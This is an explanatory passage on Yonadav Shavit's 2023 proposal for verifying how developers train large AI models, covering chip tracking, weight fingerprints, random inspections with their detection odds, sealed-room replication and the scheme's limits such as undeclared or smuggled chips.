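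In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, described one way to check how developers train large models. Governments would keep track of who owns the specialised chips that large models need. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and intermediate results. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the developer which run produced the saved fingerprints. They would then repeat a short part of that run to confirm that the record is genuine.

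Random checks can catch large violations with little effort. If 1% of a country's declared chips were used in a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. If only 0.1% were used, the chance falls to about 26%, and inspectors would need to examine around 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide among those a country has declared.

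To protect secrets, the repeat calculation could take place on computers in a sealed room that both countries had examined, with only a yes or no leaving the room. Both sides would have to trust the computers' chips, although each would suspect the other of tampering with them. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also change the result slightly even when nobody has cheated, so inspectors would have to allow some error, but not enough to hide cheating.

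Researchers have worked on many parts of this problem, but rival governments have not yet used a complete system. Such a system would also miss chips that a country never declared, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared plants. Smuggled chips therefore threaten any future agreement as well as today's export controls. Inspectors would learn how much training a model had received but not whether it was safe, so a treaty that limits dangerous abilities would also need tests of the finished models.
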